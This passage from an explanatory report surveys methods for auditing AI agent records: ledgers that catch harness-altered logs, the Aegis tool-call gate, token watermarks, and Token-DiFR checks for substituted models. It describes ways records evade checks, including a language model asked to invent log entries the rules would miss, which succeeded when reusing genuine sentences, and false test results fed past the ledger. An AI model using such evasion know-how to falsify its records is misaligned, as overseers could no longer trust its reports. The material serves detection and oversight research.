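| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude had the fewest false alarms, but it would still be a poor detector when tampering is rare. If 10 of 100 records were altered, it would flag about five of the altered records and about five clean ones.

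The researchers altered the records carefully, fixing their script until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Clumsier tampering would probably be easier to spot.

Omissions are especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude whether aider's records were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. It rejected all 14 records with the invented sentence about passing tests, because they contained no test output. But when asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

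### A second account of the same run

Any harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings. Dai and colleagues record both using programs separate from the harness. A proxy, a program that all traffic to the model must pass through, copies every request and reply. A separate monitor logs the processes the harness starts and the files it changes. Both write to a ledger the harness doesn't control.

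A program splits the ledger and the harness's record into units, such as one message or one tool result, and compares them in both directions. If L is the set of units in the ledger and R the set in the record, then

missing from the record = L \ R

added to the record = R \ L

where L \ R means everything in L that is not in R. Suppose the ledger contains "look up the mortgage", "charge 1.5%" and "tell the customer 2.0%", while the record contains only "charge 2.0%" and "tell the customer 2.0%". The first comparison finds the missing lookup and the missing 1.5%. The second finds the invented 2.0% charge. A program that checked only for missing units would overlook a sentence that the harness had added without removing anything.

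Each record format needs a short rule for splitting it into units, and some need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. The table gives the results when the program read one record at a time. "Clean" means the researchers had not altered the record.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writing falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
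| Held-out records from five harnesses, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with rules fixed beforehand, GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same rules, GPT-5.5 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm among the held-out records understates how often the program raises false alarms, because the researchers added some exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of these flags had the same harmless cause, which was that the harness never sent the final tool result back to the model.

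The tests with GPT-5.5 are stronger evidence because the researchers fixed every rule before the runs. The program raised no false alarms in 84 records, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. It also found real omissions in 15 of the 84, all tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. To check that the rules were not too lenient, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledgers of unrelated runs, and the program flagged every one.

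The researchers also gave a language model the rules and asked it to invent entries that the rules would not catch. It failed in all 65 attempts with new text but succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record. After the first round, the researchers fixed the rule so that each sentence in the ledger could count as evidence for only one sentence in the record. The fixed version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness that the original version had passed.

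Giving the ledger to the model readers didn't help them name the fault. The researchers didn't ask them to use the ledger to look for alterations, so it is unclear whether a reader could do the comparison without a program.

### What the second writer can miss

A harness could send the model the same false information that it writes in its record. Dai and colleagues created this case by changing a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the copied model traffic also contained the false result. But the monitor had logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred.

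The bank's case would be harder. If the harness changed a 1.5% charge to 2.0% before passing it to the model, the lookup would still have succeeded and the exit code would look normal. The bank would need the fee database to keep its own log of the figures it returned.

The same gap affects the last tool result of a run, which often doesn't go back to the model. For a bank, that result might be the confirmation that a letter went out. The program also doesn't check the prompts a harness writes, because no second party witnesses where they came from.

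The study covered five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks, with at most seven minutes for each run. An agent that works for days, or hands tasks to agents at other companies, would produce records that are harder to match. The method also assumes that whoever operates the ledger is honest.

### Recording an action before it happens

A system that logs an agent's actions before they happen can also block them. Nian and colleagues tested this with Aegis, which intercepts each tool call and checks it against a set of rules. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve, then writes a signed and hash-chained log entry.

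The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is a weak reason not to keep such records. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks and 6 of 500 harmless calls. The researchers selected the attacks themselves, so Aegis may not block new ones as reliably.

For the bank, Aegis could hold a letter until an employee approved it, and record both the hold and the approval. Its records show which component acted more reliably than they show the chain of people and agents behind the request. Aegis also records only the calls that pass through it, so an action that bypassed it would leave no entry.

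Nian and colleagues also scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 64% of them in tools that accepted unchecked input from a model. Only 134 of the 617 were in the scanner's highest-confidence group. The researchers treat the findings as indirect evidence that the projects are not ready for audits, since records from a system with unchecked inputs can't be trusted.

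### What can be recovered without a log?

Sometimes the log is missing, for example because someone copied an agent's output into an email. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a signature in the text. A secret key slightly shifts each agent's choice of tokens, and an auditor with the keys looks for the resulting patterns. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

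With all agent names removed from the text, the reported attribution rate was only 22% to 24%. Other methods scored 0% to 4%, so the signature still carried some information. But a random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result is hard to rely on unless the measure is much stricter than simply choosing an agent.

The method works only if the operator sets it up beforehand. It can suggest which agent wrote a sentence about the 2% charge, but it can't recover the fee schedule the agent read or show whether the agent followed the bank's rules.

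### Which model produced the answer?

A log may record which model answered, but the bank usually knows this only because its supplier told it. A supplier could save money by using a smaller model or a quantized one, whose weights it has rounded to fewer digits. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. A software fault could have the same effect, so this doesn't prove deception.

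An outsider cannot reliably check the record by running the model again and comparing the text. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can change with the workload, so the same prompt can produce different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different outputs, even though the program always chose the most probable token.

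Their method, Token-DiFR, tolerates these small differences. The supplier and the auditor share a seed, a number that determines all the random choices. For each possible token i, the program adds random noise gᵢ to the model's score zᵢ and picks the token with the highest total:

sᵢ = zᵢ + τgᵢ

τ is the temperature. With the right kind of noise, this is equivalent to sampling from the softmax probabilities. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model on the same text, calculates the same totals and measures how far the total for the supplier's token falls below the total for the auditor's choice.

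In the earlier example, "2" has a score of 3 and "3" has a score of 1. If the noise is 0.2 for "2" and 0.9 for "3", the totals at a temperature of 1 are 3.2 and 1.9, so the auditor expects "2". If the supplier returned "3", the totals differ by 1.3. One such difference proves little, but an auditor can average the differences over hundreds of tokens. With an honest supplier, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

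Token-DiFR distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens. Smaller deviations were harder to detect. On one model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was difficult to separate from the normal variation between types of chip.

The check could also expose a reply rewritten in the log, because the new words would probably not match the auditor's choices. It couldn't reveal the deletion of a whole exchange. It also requires a trusted copy of the model, so a bank that rents a closed model would need an independent auditor with access to the weights.

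There are other options, each with a drawback:

- The supplier can send compressed fingerprints of the network's internal values. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantization from just two tokens this way. But a dishonest supplier could write any text it liked, run the model over it and send matching fingerprints.
- A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the weights. By one estimate that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.
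- An auditor can compare a service's outputs with samples from the claimed model. *One Token Is Enough* investigates whether one-token answers to simple prompts can serve as a fingerprint, and *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes another test for substituted models, based on likelihoods. Such tests can work through an ordinary chat interface, but they check the service in general and can't prove which model wrote last Tuesday's reply.

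### What a complete log leaves out

Even a complete and truthful log doesn't show why the model acted, but it does preserve the model version and the material an engineer needs to run a removal test.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their recorder. They argue that its form varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that suppliers may forbid customers to log it. Including it would give an auditor more information, but the auditor could use the ledger to confirm only that the model wrote "I checked the schedule", not that it used what it found there.

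A second writer is also less useful if the same company controls both. Separate passwords and departments can protect the ledger from a faulty harness or a dishonest employee, but not from a bank that decides to rewrite both writers' records.

Dai and colleagues checked the ledger against the model supplier's own copies of the model calls. They retrieved copies of all 708 calls from the first three harnesses run with GPT-5.5, and each matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the supplier returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, though these also matched. A supplier's copy covers only what passed between the harness and the model, so it wouldn't show that a letter had gone to the wrong address.

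If the company that develops the model also runs the agent, it controls the supplier's copy too. Publishing fingerprints would stop the company from changing its account later, but the account could have been false from the start. An outsider would then need records held by others who dealt with the agent, such as a payment company or the customer. The bank could make this easier by giving customers a signed copy of each conversation when it ends. The copy wouldn't show which schedule the agent had opened, but the bank couldn't later deny that its agent had quoted 2%.
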